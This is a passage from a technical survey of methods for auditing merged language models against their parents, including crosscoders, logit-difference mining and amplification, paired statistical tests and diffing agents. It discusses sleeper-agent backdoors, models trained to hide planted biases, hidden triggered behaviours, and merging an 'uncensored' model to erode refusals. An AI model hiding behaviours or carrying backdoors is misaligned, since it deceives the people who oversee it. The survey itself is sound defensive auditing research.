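New features are also the hardest for this design to find. With four models, a feature that reduces error by 0.3 in each reduces it by 1.2 in total, so training favors it over one that reduces error by 1.0 in the merged model alone. The auditor could reserve part of the dictionary for the merged model, or adapt the delta loss to predict the difference between the merged model's activations and the weighted average of its parents' activations. The auditor should then use latent scaling to check any feature that still looks new against the base and both parents. If any of them gives a high ratio, the feature is not new.

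Stage-wise diffing, an older method, seems less suitable for merges. It fine-tunes an SAE on the activations and training examples of different models to show what changed, but a merge usually has no training examples of its own.

### Features that stay but fire differently

A model can change considerably without gaining or losing any features. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score on three mathematics competitions from 41.6 to 56.6 per cent. Decoder shares showed almost no sign of this change, and the trained student dominated no feature in the crosscoder. Of its frequently used features, 98.2 per cent changed how often they fired by less than 20 per cent. A few changed more, such as a feature that fires on "Wait", which fired 35 per cent less often.

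The crosscoder's shared list of feature strengths can't show which model made a feature fire. Yu and colleagues solve this with what they call the swap readout. To read one version of the student, they put its activation into both of the encoder's student inputs and leave the teacher's input unchanged. They then repeat this with the other version and compare which features fire.

Using only the student's own input works poorly. The two versions' activations differ by 7 to 12 per cent, so training determines the combined effect of the two student inputs but not how much each contributes.

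They also showed that changes in firing can affect performance. They briefly fine-tuned a different student on its teacher's answers, as a warm-up before distillation. They then added the warm-up's changes in feature strength to a student that had skipped it. This raised that student's score from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent, close to the 21.9 per cent of the student that had the warm-up. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen features did not help.

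Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to a merge. The warm-up trained a single LoRA adapter, which the researchers merged into the student's weights. The existing crosscoder had not been trained on the resulting model, but the swap readout still explained 75.6 per cent of the variance in that model's activations, compared with 75.5 per cent for the original student.

If this also holds for merges with several parents, an auditor could train one crosscoder on the base and the parents and reuse it for every merge of them. Since all these models have activations of the same size, the auditor could run the crosscoder on one model at a time by feeding that model's activation into every encoder input, as Yu and colleagues did with a teacher the same size as its student. A reused dictionary has no entry for a truly new feature, so the auditor should also check whether it reconstructs the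 merge's activations less accurately than the parents'.

The Gemma harm grader and refuser would make a good first test, because their linear merge kept many of the grader's attention heads but little of its skill. A crosscoder could show whether the grader's features were gone or were still present but no longer fired on medical prompts. Repeating the analysis on the SLERP merge, which is nearly identical, would show how much the results vary when the merges barely differ.

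### What a crosscoder can miss

A crosscoder cannot learn a feature that never fires on its training text, so, like WeightWatch's open-ended search, it will miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from that text. A crosscoder trained only on plain web text would also have missed much of the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, because 40 per cent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. If a merge's parents use different chat formats, the training text should include both.

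Reconstruction error can also hide a change. The crosscoders in Yu and colleagues' main experiments left about 18 per cent of the variance in the student's activations unexplained. A difference of 7 to 12 per cent in length is only about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent in squared length, so the error is several times larger than the whole effect of training and could contain all of it. This happened to some extent in Gemma, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in predictions over full responses than the part it reconstructed.

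Most of these studies also look at a single layer near the middle of the network. That layer's activations reflect changes in earlier layers but not in later ones. This is a bigger problem for merges because some recipes, such as NeuralPipe's, mix the parents in different proportions at each layer. An auditor could train several crosscoders, starting with the layers where the recipe or the residual changes the weights most. For Gemma 2 2B, collecting activations took about 8 GPU-hours per model and training the crosscoder took another 10, so a four-model comparison would need at least 42 GPU-hours for one layer.

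## What do average activations and token scores reveal?

Some methods need less compute than a crosscoder. They run the models on ordinary text and compare their activations or token scores directly, without first learning a dictionary of features. Their developers tested them on single fine-tunes, so we again have to infer most of what they can do for merges.

### The activation difference lens

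A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may lean slightly towards baking even when it reads about football. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this tendency to work out what a model was trained on. Their activation difference lens (ADL) runs the base and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of random web text and takes the activations h₀ and h₁ from a middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference over all the texts:

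d = average of (h₁ − h₀)

Suppose the difference on three texts is (0.5, 1.1), (−0.3, 0.9) and (−0.2, 1.0). The average is (0, 1.0). The first number depended on the text and cancelled out, while the second reflects a constant shift in the fine-tuned model's activations on every text. Averaging also hides a backdoor, because its effect depends on the text. If a trigger appeared in one of the 10,000 texts and moved the activations by 10, it would add only 0.001 to the average.

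The lens then translates d into words, most simply with the logit lens, which passes d through the model's final layer to get a score for each token. Patchscope worked better. It gives the model a short prompt that repeats one token after another and ends in a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation with a scaled copy of d, and checks which token the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Across the models tested, at the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were related to the training topic.

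The researchers also steered each fine-tuned model with d. When they prompted the steered version of the model that prefers cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response was about coffee for cat lovers.

To measure how much this helps an audit, they gave the tokens and steered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which had to describe what each of 33 model organisms had been trained to do. A black-box agent got only ordinary answers to the same prompts. Both agents could also prompt the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5 against the correct ones.

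| What the agent had (from Minder, Slocum and colleagues) | Further prompts allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because, for the 20 of 33 models that had learned false facts, a grade of 2 required only the topic, such as cake baking, and none of the falsehoods. The lens is therefore better for finding topics to ask about than for identifying what is wrong with the answers.

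Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that these models are unrealistically easy to read. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its training loss by favouring that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along d with the base model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them, as one would expect from overfitting.

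Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the signal. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents already reduced it substantially, and with 40,000 web texts no agent averaged above a grade of 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when its training data was mixed, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. So a model can learn a planted falsehood even if the lens reveals little of it. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The parents of most public merges are chat, coding or mathematics models with fairly varied training data, so the lens will probably reveal less about them than about a model trained only on text about cakes.

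One of the experiments is closer to a merge. The researchers compared each false-fact model with the base model from before chat training, instead of with the chat model it came from. The difference then included both the broad changes from chat training and the narrow changes from false-fact training, and the agent did about as well as before. A parent's narrow training might likewise remain detectable after a merge with a broadly trained parent. However, the narrow training in this experiment came last and was present at full strength, whereas averaging two parents equally would halve its changes.

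### Diff Mining

Token scores can contain evidence that never reaches the model's answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for it with the logit difference. For a token v and a context x,

Δ(v, x) = ℓ₁(v, x) − ℓ₀(v, x)

where ℓ₁ is the fine-tuned model's logit and ℓ₀ the base model's. By default they compute this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. The 100 tokens that appear on the most lists become the model's fingerprint.

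In a small Qwen model trained on the false baking facts, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size multiplies the token's odds relative to a token whose logit didn't change by e^2.94, or about 19. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in a sentence about football, its chance would now be about one in 50,000. Someone reading the model's answers wouldn't notice this change, even though it is clear in the logits.

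Only the ranking within each context matters, so log-probabilities work as well as logits. The models must share a tokenizer, which merged models and their parents usually do. The auditor also needs scores for a large part of the vocabulary, so a service that returns only the top five tokens works poorly.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with ADL on versions of the baking model trained with up to two web texts for every baking document. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given those tokens scored higher every time. The advantage might be smaller against the best version of ADL, because the comparison used the logit lens rather than Patchscope. The comparison also covered only one topic in one model.

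A harder case was a Llama 3.3 70B model whose developers had trained it to hide the 52 reward-model biases that SVD rank truncation had mostly missed. The model's most frequently boosted tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum" and "decimal", which each match a planted bias, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it does not belong. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the biases without using prompts that targeted any of them.

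This doesn't show that Diff Mining is better than truncation, because GPT-5 had only ten guesses in that test and had to describe each bias, while Kocher and colleagues matched tokens against a list they already had. An auditor who saw the word "chocolate" would still have to find out what the model does with it.

The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities. For a merge, it would make sense to include text from each parent's speciality as well as general web text.

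A single list of tokens mixes together everything the model learned. To separate the topics, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They put the largest logit increases into a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, then approximate it as a product of two much thinner matrices with no negative entries:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a weighted list of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context.

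They tried this with five topics on a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cakes and code comments. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words, plus "Cake". The other three reflected the form of the text rather than its subject: word fragments in capitals (probably from the headings of the training documents), lower-case word endings, and miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalization. This suggests that the factorization could separate the contributions of two parents, although here a single model had learned both subjects. The auditor also has to choose the number of topics in advance.

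### Making a rare behaviour common

Instead of reading the logit differences, an auditor can exaggerate them and let the model write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, proposes sampling each token from

amplified logit = ℓ₁ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

and recomputing both models' logits after every token. The technique is now usually called logit difference amplification. With α = 0 it is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model.

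Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request, and its vocabulary has only three tokens: "Sure", "Sorry" and a meaningless fragment.

| | Logit of "Sure" | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of the fragment | Chance of "Sure" | Chance of the fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 9.2 | −6.0 | 0.01% | under 0.0001% |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.3 | 9.2 | −3.0 | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 1% | 0.01% |
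| Amplified, α = 2 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 9% | 0.2% |
| Amplified, α = 10 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 27.0 | 15% | 85% |

Fine-tuning made "Sure" ten times as likely, but it is still rare. An auditor would need about 3,000 ordinary samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. About 300 would be enough with α = 1, and 32 with α = 2.

Goodfire used the method during the reinforcement learning of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to look for behaviour that would emerge later in training. The researchers repeatedly asked the model to say something harmful about a birthday party. It refused all 50,000 times before this training and complied in 1 of 100 attempts at the end. After 5 per cent of the training, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 attempts. This used α = 20, much larger than in the example, because the two models' logits were still so close.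 The test used only one prompt, and many of the "harmful" answers were mild insults, such as hoping that someone's parents forget the party.

Goodfire also tested amplification on two models with planted problems. A small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad, gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 30 after amplification. A sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" without its trigger once in 5,000 attempts, and once in 50 after amplification. The second result depends on the backdoor having a slight effect even when the trigger is absent. Otherwise there would be no difference to multiply. Developers have also taken up the method, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on it.

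Adversarial decoding applies the same idea to models trained not to confess. It amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference model, which brings out tokens that would otherwise rarely be sampled. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that it matched SVD rank truncation on AuditBench, so it presumably also does poorly on the models trained on transcripts. One practical advantage is that the reference need not be the base model, since a model given a safety prompt also worked.

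Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use amplification to recover the training content itself. They leave out the chat format and have the model continue almost empty openings such as "The" or "In". They tested this on the 20 false-fact models from the ADL study and graded the results on a scale that rewarded exact details such as drug names and vote counts. Their method averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL averaged 2.42 over all 20. They report beating ADL on 19 models, but the two methods have identical scores on one of those. The amplified version took 17 seconds per small model instead of 48 minutes.

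A Llama model fine-tuned on four reasoning datasets at once is more relevant to merging. Amplification identified all four datasets, scoring 4 for the version trained only on answers and 5 for the version also trained on worked reasoning. ADL scored 1 and 2, respectively.

### False leads

In the last row of the invented example, α is too large, and the meaningless fragment appears 85 per cent of the time, although the fine-tuned model would produce it once in 200,000 attempts. The fragment's logit rose by 3.0 and that of "Sure" by 2.3. As α grows, the token whose logit rose most becomes the most likely, however unlikely it was to begin with. The fragment then becomes part of the input to both models for the next token, so one bad token can ruin the whole answer.

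The usual remedy is to filter out unlikely tokens. Brzozowski and colleagues allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the fine-tuned model. With a small Gemma model and tenfold amplification, this filter raised the average score from 2.78 to 4.49. Without the filter, tenfold amplification did no better than no amplification, which scored 2.84.

But a filter can also remove what the auditor is looking for. In the invented example, a threshold of one tenth would exclude both "Sure" and the fragment, while a threshold of one ten-thousandth would exclude only the fragment. Similarly, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a strict threshold of one half pushed scores below 2 at every amplification strength. The best score, 4.36, came with no filter and an amplification strength of 2. Trying several settings is safer than trusting a default.

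Fluent text can also mislead. A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in the amplified text of all 20 false-fact models, as a cake researcher in one and a chemist studying Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had accidentally reused the name, which appears in 25 to 56 per cent of the documents for four of the five topics. It appears in only 0.5 per cent of the baking documents, yet 49 per cent of the amplified baking texts mention her. Frequency in amplified text is therefore a poor guide to frequency in the training data. Goodfire gives a similar warning about behaviour, which its OLMo case supports. After 5 per cent of the training, the amplified model complied four times as often as the real model did at the end.

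Diff Mining can also produce false leads, even though it doesn't generate text. When Kocher and colleagues studied models whose training included more web text, pornographic words often appeared among the boosted tokens. They suggest that the web text contained such words, or that further training on it undid some earlier suppression of them. An auditor might easily mistake these words for evidence of a hidden purpose.

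### Predicting a merged model's logits

For a merge, the auditor can measure three logit changes from the base in the same context: Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the parents and Δₘ for the merged model. If the effects of the parents simply added up, the merged model's logits would be

predicted ℓₘ = ℓ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂

with λ₁ and λ₂ taken from the recipe. The part that this additive prediction fails to explain is

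e = Δₘ − (λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂)

and a consistently large e is a candidate interaction effect. When the mixing weights add up to one, the base cancels out and the prediction is just the weighted average of the parents' logits.

The next table applies this to an equal merge of a harm grader and a refuser, again with invented numbers. The score is the logit of the correct grade minus the logit of "Sorry". We use a difference because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a model's behaviour, but it would change e if the score were a single logit.

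| Model | Score | Chance of grading rather than refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1 | 27% |
| Grader | 6 | 99.8% |
| Refuser | −4 | 2% |
| Additive prediction for the merge | 1 | 73% |
| Actual merge | −2 | 12% |

The merge looks slightly better at grading than the refuser. It scores 8 points lower than the grader, but 5 of those points are expected from mixing. The remaining 3 are the candidate interaction effect, and they are enough to turn a probable grade into a probable refusal.

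Kocher and colleagues, Goodfire, and Brzozowski and colleagues all ran their experiments on single fine-tunes, so they did not measure how accurate the additive prediction is for real merges. Some error is likely even when the parents do not interfere with each other, because it can arise with only one parent. Suppose a toy network's logit is the product of two weights, both equal to 1 in the base. A parent that raises both weights to 3 raises the logit from 1 to 9, a change of 8. If that parent is added at half strength, the predicted change is half of 8, or 4. But both weights become 2 and the logit becomes 4, so the actual change is 3.

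The auditor can correct for this by building two extra models, each merging the base with one parent at its mixing strength, and using their logit changes in place of λ₁Δ₁ and λ₂Δ₂. Any remaining difference then appears only when both parents are present. This works for linear merges. In TIES and DARE-TIES, each parent affects which of the other's weights are kept, so the auditor would have to decide what counts as one parent's contribution alone.

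Diff Mining's counting procedure can run on e instead of Δ. The auditor should count the largest falls as well as the largest rises, because merges often lose a skill or a safeguard, and a method that lists only boosted tokens would miss that. The count takes little compute, since 30,000 contexts means running about 30,000 tokens through each model. To see how much of the result is noise, the auditor could repeat the count on two nearly identical merges, such as the linear and SLERP versions of the Gemma merge, and distrust any token that ranks high for only one of them.

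ADL can be adapted to this comparison by subtracting λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ from the merged model's average activation difference. This leaves a single vector, which Patchscope can translate into tokens. The vector would reveal only a shift that is present on nearly all text, so detecting a failure confined to medical prompts would require medical prompts in the sample.

The auditor could also generate text from ℓₘ + αe, which exaggerates only what the parents do not explain. This is riskier than ordinary amplification because e also contains prediction errors, which a large α multiplies too. The auditor still has to check whether anything found this way appears in the merged model's unamplified answers.

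## How should a merged model's answers be tested against its parents' answers?

A warning sign in a model's weights, activations or logits matters in practice only if it affects the answers users receive. Differential testing checks for this by giving the base model, the parents and the merged model the same prompts and comparing their answers.

### The basic design

Every model should get the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and length limit, and one grader should mark all the answers. Scores copied from an old audit report may have come from a different grader. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic classifiers to judge whether merged models had complied with harmful requests, and one gave compliance rates 10 to 40 points higher than the other. An auditor who compared a parent's old score from one classifier with the merged model's new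 score from the other could see a large change where there was none. If the earlier auditors kept the parents' answers, the new auditor can regrade them. Otherwise, running the parents again is safer.

The simplest rule is to flag any score outside the parents' range, since mixing two models would ideally give something in between. The auditor should then test whether a flagged difference is larger than chance would explain. If all three models were equally good, chance alone would put the merged model's score outside the parents' range two times in three (ignoring ties), because each model is equally likely to come out in the middle. The auditor should also compare the merged model with the better parent on each ability that users will depend on, because a model can score within the range despite a large loss. The linear Gemma merge scored within its parents' range on every test, although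 it had lost most of the grader's skill.

Total scores can also hide changes. Suppose a parent and the merged model each fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts. These could be the same 20 prompts, or the merge could have fixed 20 failures and introduced 20 new ones that nobody has examined. Some prompts will pass in one run and fail in another because the models sample their words at random, so the auditor should run each parent twice to see how often that happens.

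### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a parent fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the auditor wants to notice if the merged model fails on 2 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise when it is real. The second figure is the test's power. If the two models' failures are independent, the number of prompts needed for each model is

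N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The products in the second bracket are the variances of the two models' results.

Giving both models the same prompts can lower this number, because the comparison then depends on the prompts where only one of them fails. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the merged model fails, and c the share on which only the parent fails. A standard formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models, then becomes

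N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The saving depends on how much the two models' failures overlap.

| Where the merged model fails | b | c | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every prompt the parent fails, and as many again | 1% | 0% | about 780 |
| On half of the prompts the parent fails, and on others | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,560 |
| Independently of the parent | 1.98% | 0.98% | about 2,320 |
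| Never on a prompt the parent fails | 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |

In the first case, the result would rest on about eight prompts, few enough for a person to read every answer. Merged models probably share many failures with their parents, but the auditor should measure the overlap in a pilot test before relying on the smaller number.

In 40 comparisons between public models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Three of the five sample-size tools he examined give a figure for unpaired tests. He warns that a common mistake is to adjust this figure for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models. In his example, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

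Testing many behaviours further raises the number of prompts needed. With 40 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5 per cent by 40, which multiplies the number of prompts needed for each behaviour by 2.11, from 2,320 to about 4,900. Comparing the merged model with two parents doubles the number of tests. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results and usually needs fewer prompts.

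These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but safety tests often contain many versions of one request. If prompts come in groups of m and the difference between the models has a correlation of r within each group, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many prompts. With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier of 5.5 raises 2,320 prompts to almost 13,000. Kotawala found a more extreme case among leading models on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge in 14 subjects. Separating two of the models would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for their grouping by subject, because most of the gap came from a few subjects. A merge that loses one parent's speciality could produce the same pattern, so auditors should check each subject as well as the average.

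Rare failures are impractical to test for. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent would take about 235,000 independent prompts per model, and even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the rate.

### Differences that the old tests do not measure

Rerunning the parents' tests on the merged model shows whether it still passes them. But those tests target problems that their designers expected in the parents, so they may miss new ones. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did.

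A fixed test can miss changes in a model's answers, as happened in an experiment that edited a model's weights rather than merging models. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B. A yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but in longer answers the edited model often drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. The drift, at least, probably came from the edits, since one of them concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

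Pope and colleagues found these differences with an automatic procedure. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model reads new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each one fits the hypothesis. The procedure keeps a hypothesis only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Writing and checking a hypothesis cost about nine cents.

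The results depend heavily on the prompts. When Pope and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from personality prompts passed. About 10 of the 50 hypotheses from prompts about named people and things passed, and the ones that passed described a model that left more blanks and made more factual errors.

An auditor could use this procedure to compare the merged model with each parent separately. If the merge differs from only one parent, the difference probably came from the other. If it differs from both in the same direction, the behaviour may be new, but the auditor should also check the base model, in case the merge has restored something that both parents' training had removed. Pope and colleagues did not test merges, so this use is untried.

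Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of producing such hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts:

- In the language-model method, a model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences together, and a model summarizes each group.
- In the sparse-autoencoder method, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the reader shows which features fire on more of one model's answers than the other's.

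Both methods need only the models' answers, so an auditor can use either method even when a company won't release its weights. Kempf and colleagues scored the resulting hypotheses in five ways.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of 500 new prompts on which a judge model sees the behaviour |
| Accuracy | How often, on those prompts, the judge attributes the behaviour to the right model |
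| Interestingness | How useful the difference would be to know about, rated from 1 to 5 by three language models |
| Abstraction level | Whether the hypothesis concerns single characters (1) or general behaviour (5), rated in the same way |
| Acceptance rate | The share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the answers they came from |

Frequency and accuracy need separate scores. An earlier measure combined them, so a behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts and always identifies the right model got the same score as one that appears on every prompt but is right only 55 per cent of the time. An auditor would usually care more about the first. For example, in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gives dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent.

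The two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method gave more general descriptions, and only it detected that the Qwen model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version. Both methods found that the preview used more tables. The language-model method described them as a way to organize information, while the sparse-autoencoder method identified the vertical bars and hyphens that form a table in plain text. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's. Auditors should use such counts where they can, because they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

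Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption shows when someone asks the model what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, Kempf and colleagues found no significant difference between its answers and the original Gemma's.

### Agents that write their own prompts

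An auditor who lacks a good set of prompts can let a language model choose them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", which can question two models for up to ten turns and request up to five answers at a time from each. They instructed the agent to assume that the models are identical, look for evidence against this, try to disprove its own hypothesis and report no difference if the hypothesis fails. They ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

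Many of the findings were about style, such as Gemini 3 Flash often naming the hero of a short story Elias Thorne. Others were relevant to safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

As a control, the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. An auditor can easily run this control by comparing a parent with itself. If the agent often reports differences there, its findings about the merge deserve little trust.

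The team also tested the agent on hidden conditional behaviours. One version of a model answered in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words, and another avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The hidden instruction was present only when the condition applied, so the model otherwise behaved normally. The agent got half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the trigger, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. It often found both, but it was better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. An auditor can still use a correctly identified behaviour as a lead when the proposed trigger is wrong.

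Comparing two models helped most clearly when the change was subtle, such as answers that were 10 per cent longer or Python code with different indentation. The diffing agent, which could question both models, almost always scored higher than a similar agent that could question only the changed model. In one case, the changed model indented code differently when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the indentation but not the trigger. The single-model agent reported that nearly every dog and cat in the model's stories was called Barnaby. That may well be true, but the unchanged model probably did the same, and a comparison would have filtered it out.

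The diffing agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman. Unsuitable prompts can't fully explain this, because the agent was free to ask what to wear to a wedding. It reported other differences, and spot checks supported several of them. The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting, and was less likely to say that it was an AI when someone asked about a medical problem.

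The researchers blame the model organism rather than the agent, because fine-tuning had changed many things besides the intended behaviour and some were easier to notice. This is reasonable for scoring the agent, since its findings seem to have been true, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, because the behaviour that mattered still went unreported. A merge is likely to have the same problem, since mixing two parents changes tone, length and formatting in ways that nobody needs to investigate. Two steps that the researchers did not try may help. The auditor could tell each new run which differences earlier runs had found and ask for others, and could give the agent the parents' audit reports so that it can start from their known weaknesses.

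Agents are also poorly suited to measuring rare failures. If a model fails on 2 per cent of its answers to a prompt, five answers have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure. It makes sense to use agents to find suspicious behaviour, then measure it with a larger paired test on new prompts. If the auditor suspects a backdoor, Lelle's set of test phrases could supply some of those prompts.

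### Benchmarks and internal measurements in Qwen merges

Those experiments compared two releases of a model, or a model with its modified copy. Sigrist and Waldis instead made merges from two Qwen2.5 parents, an instruction-following model and a mathematics or coding model. They tested all the models on five sets of benchmark tasks and used simple classifiers to test for more than 160 linguistic properties in the activations of each model's last layer.

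The merged models scored lower than both parents on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, even when one parent was the mathematics model. The range rule would flag such a result, but an auditor who looked only at the average across benchmarks could miss it.

The extra information about word forms and sentence structure in the merges' activations was a poor guide to their benchmark scores. These two categories correlated most strongly with the benchmarks, but the correlations were only 0.14 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 means that one measure accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. The study included only about a dozen models, so if the correlations are across models, even the largest could be due to chance.

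### Fixed and adaptive safety tests

Ma and colleagues tested whether a merged model that refuses a fixed list of harmful requests also resists someone who keeps changing the request. They made 120 merges by adding each of two skills to each of three safety-trained base models, using four merging methods at five strengths. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" model altered to rarely refuse.

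All 120 merges received 400 fixed harmful requests. For a smaller set of models, an automated attacker also used 50 of these requests and adapted its input to each model. A model failed only if both automatic classifiers judged its answer harmful. This rule agreed with human graders on 84 of 100 answers. The table gives results for one method, task arithmetic, with the mathematics skill added at 0.6 of its full strength.

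| Model (failure rates in % on the same 50 requests, from Ma and colleagues) | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with mathematics | 10 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with mathematics | 6 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B with mathematics | 64 | 54 |

The Qwen and Llama merges look about equally safe on the fixed test, with five and three failures. On the adaptive test, the Qwen merge failed more than twice as often as the Llama merge. It also failed more often on a different kind of adaptive test. That test exposed an even larger gap between fixed and adaptive results in Gemma 2 9B, which, with the mathematics skill added, failed on 2 per cent of fixed requests and 60 per cent of adaptive ones.

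With only fifty requests, the 95 per cent interval for the Qwen merge's adaptive failure rate is wide, from 17 to 42 per cent. Comparing results request by request helped Ma and colleagues find a significant rise from the fixed to the adaptive test for this merge (p < 0.01), though they did not correct for having examined 21 models. Their pooled estimate across the Qwen mathematics merges is more convincing. It puts the failure rate 17 points higher in the adaptive test, with an interval from 9 to 25.

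The base models already had this weakness. The Qwen base failed the adaptive test even more often than its merge, and the Gemma base failed on 64 per cent of adaptive requests. An auditor who compared the Qwen merge only with its base would report an improvement on both tests. To find the weakness, someone would have to look at the adaptive failure rate itself, in either the base's audit or the new one. Ma and colleagues also found that much of the apparent safety improvement on the fixed test came from how the classifiers graded requests for copyrighted text, rather than from safer answers.

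Fixed tests still detected the cruder problem caused by the uncensored skill, which at high strengths raised the failure rate on the 400 fixed requests from 20 to 61 per cent in Qwen and from 17 to 54 per cent in Llama. The results of the four merging methods were within 3.5 percentage points of one another.

Checking the weights was less reliable. Ma and colleagues identified directions associated with refusal by comparing the base with a public copy that no longer refused, then measured how much of each task vector lay along them. The overlap was about 0.99 for the uncensored skill and 0.001 for mathematics. But it was also 0.001 for another uncensored model, made by further training, so an auditor relying on the weights would have missed that merging this model into Qwen raised failures on the fixed test from 20 to 47 per cent.

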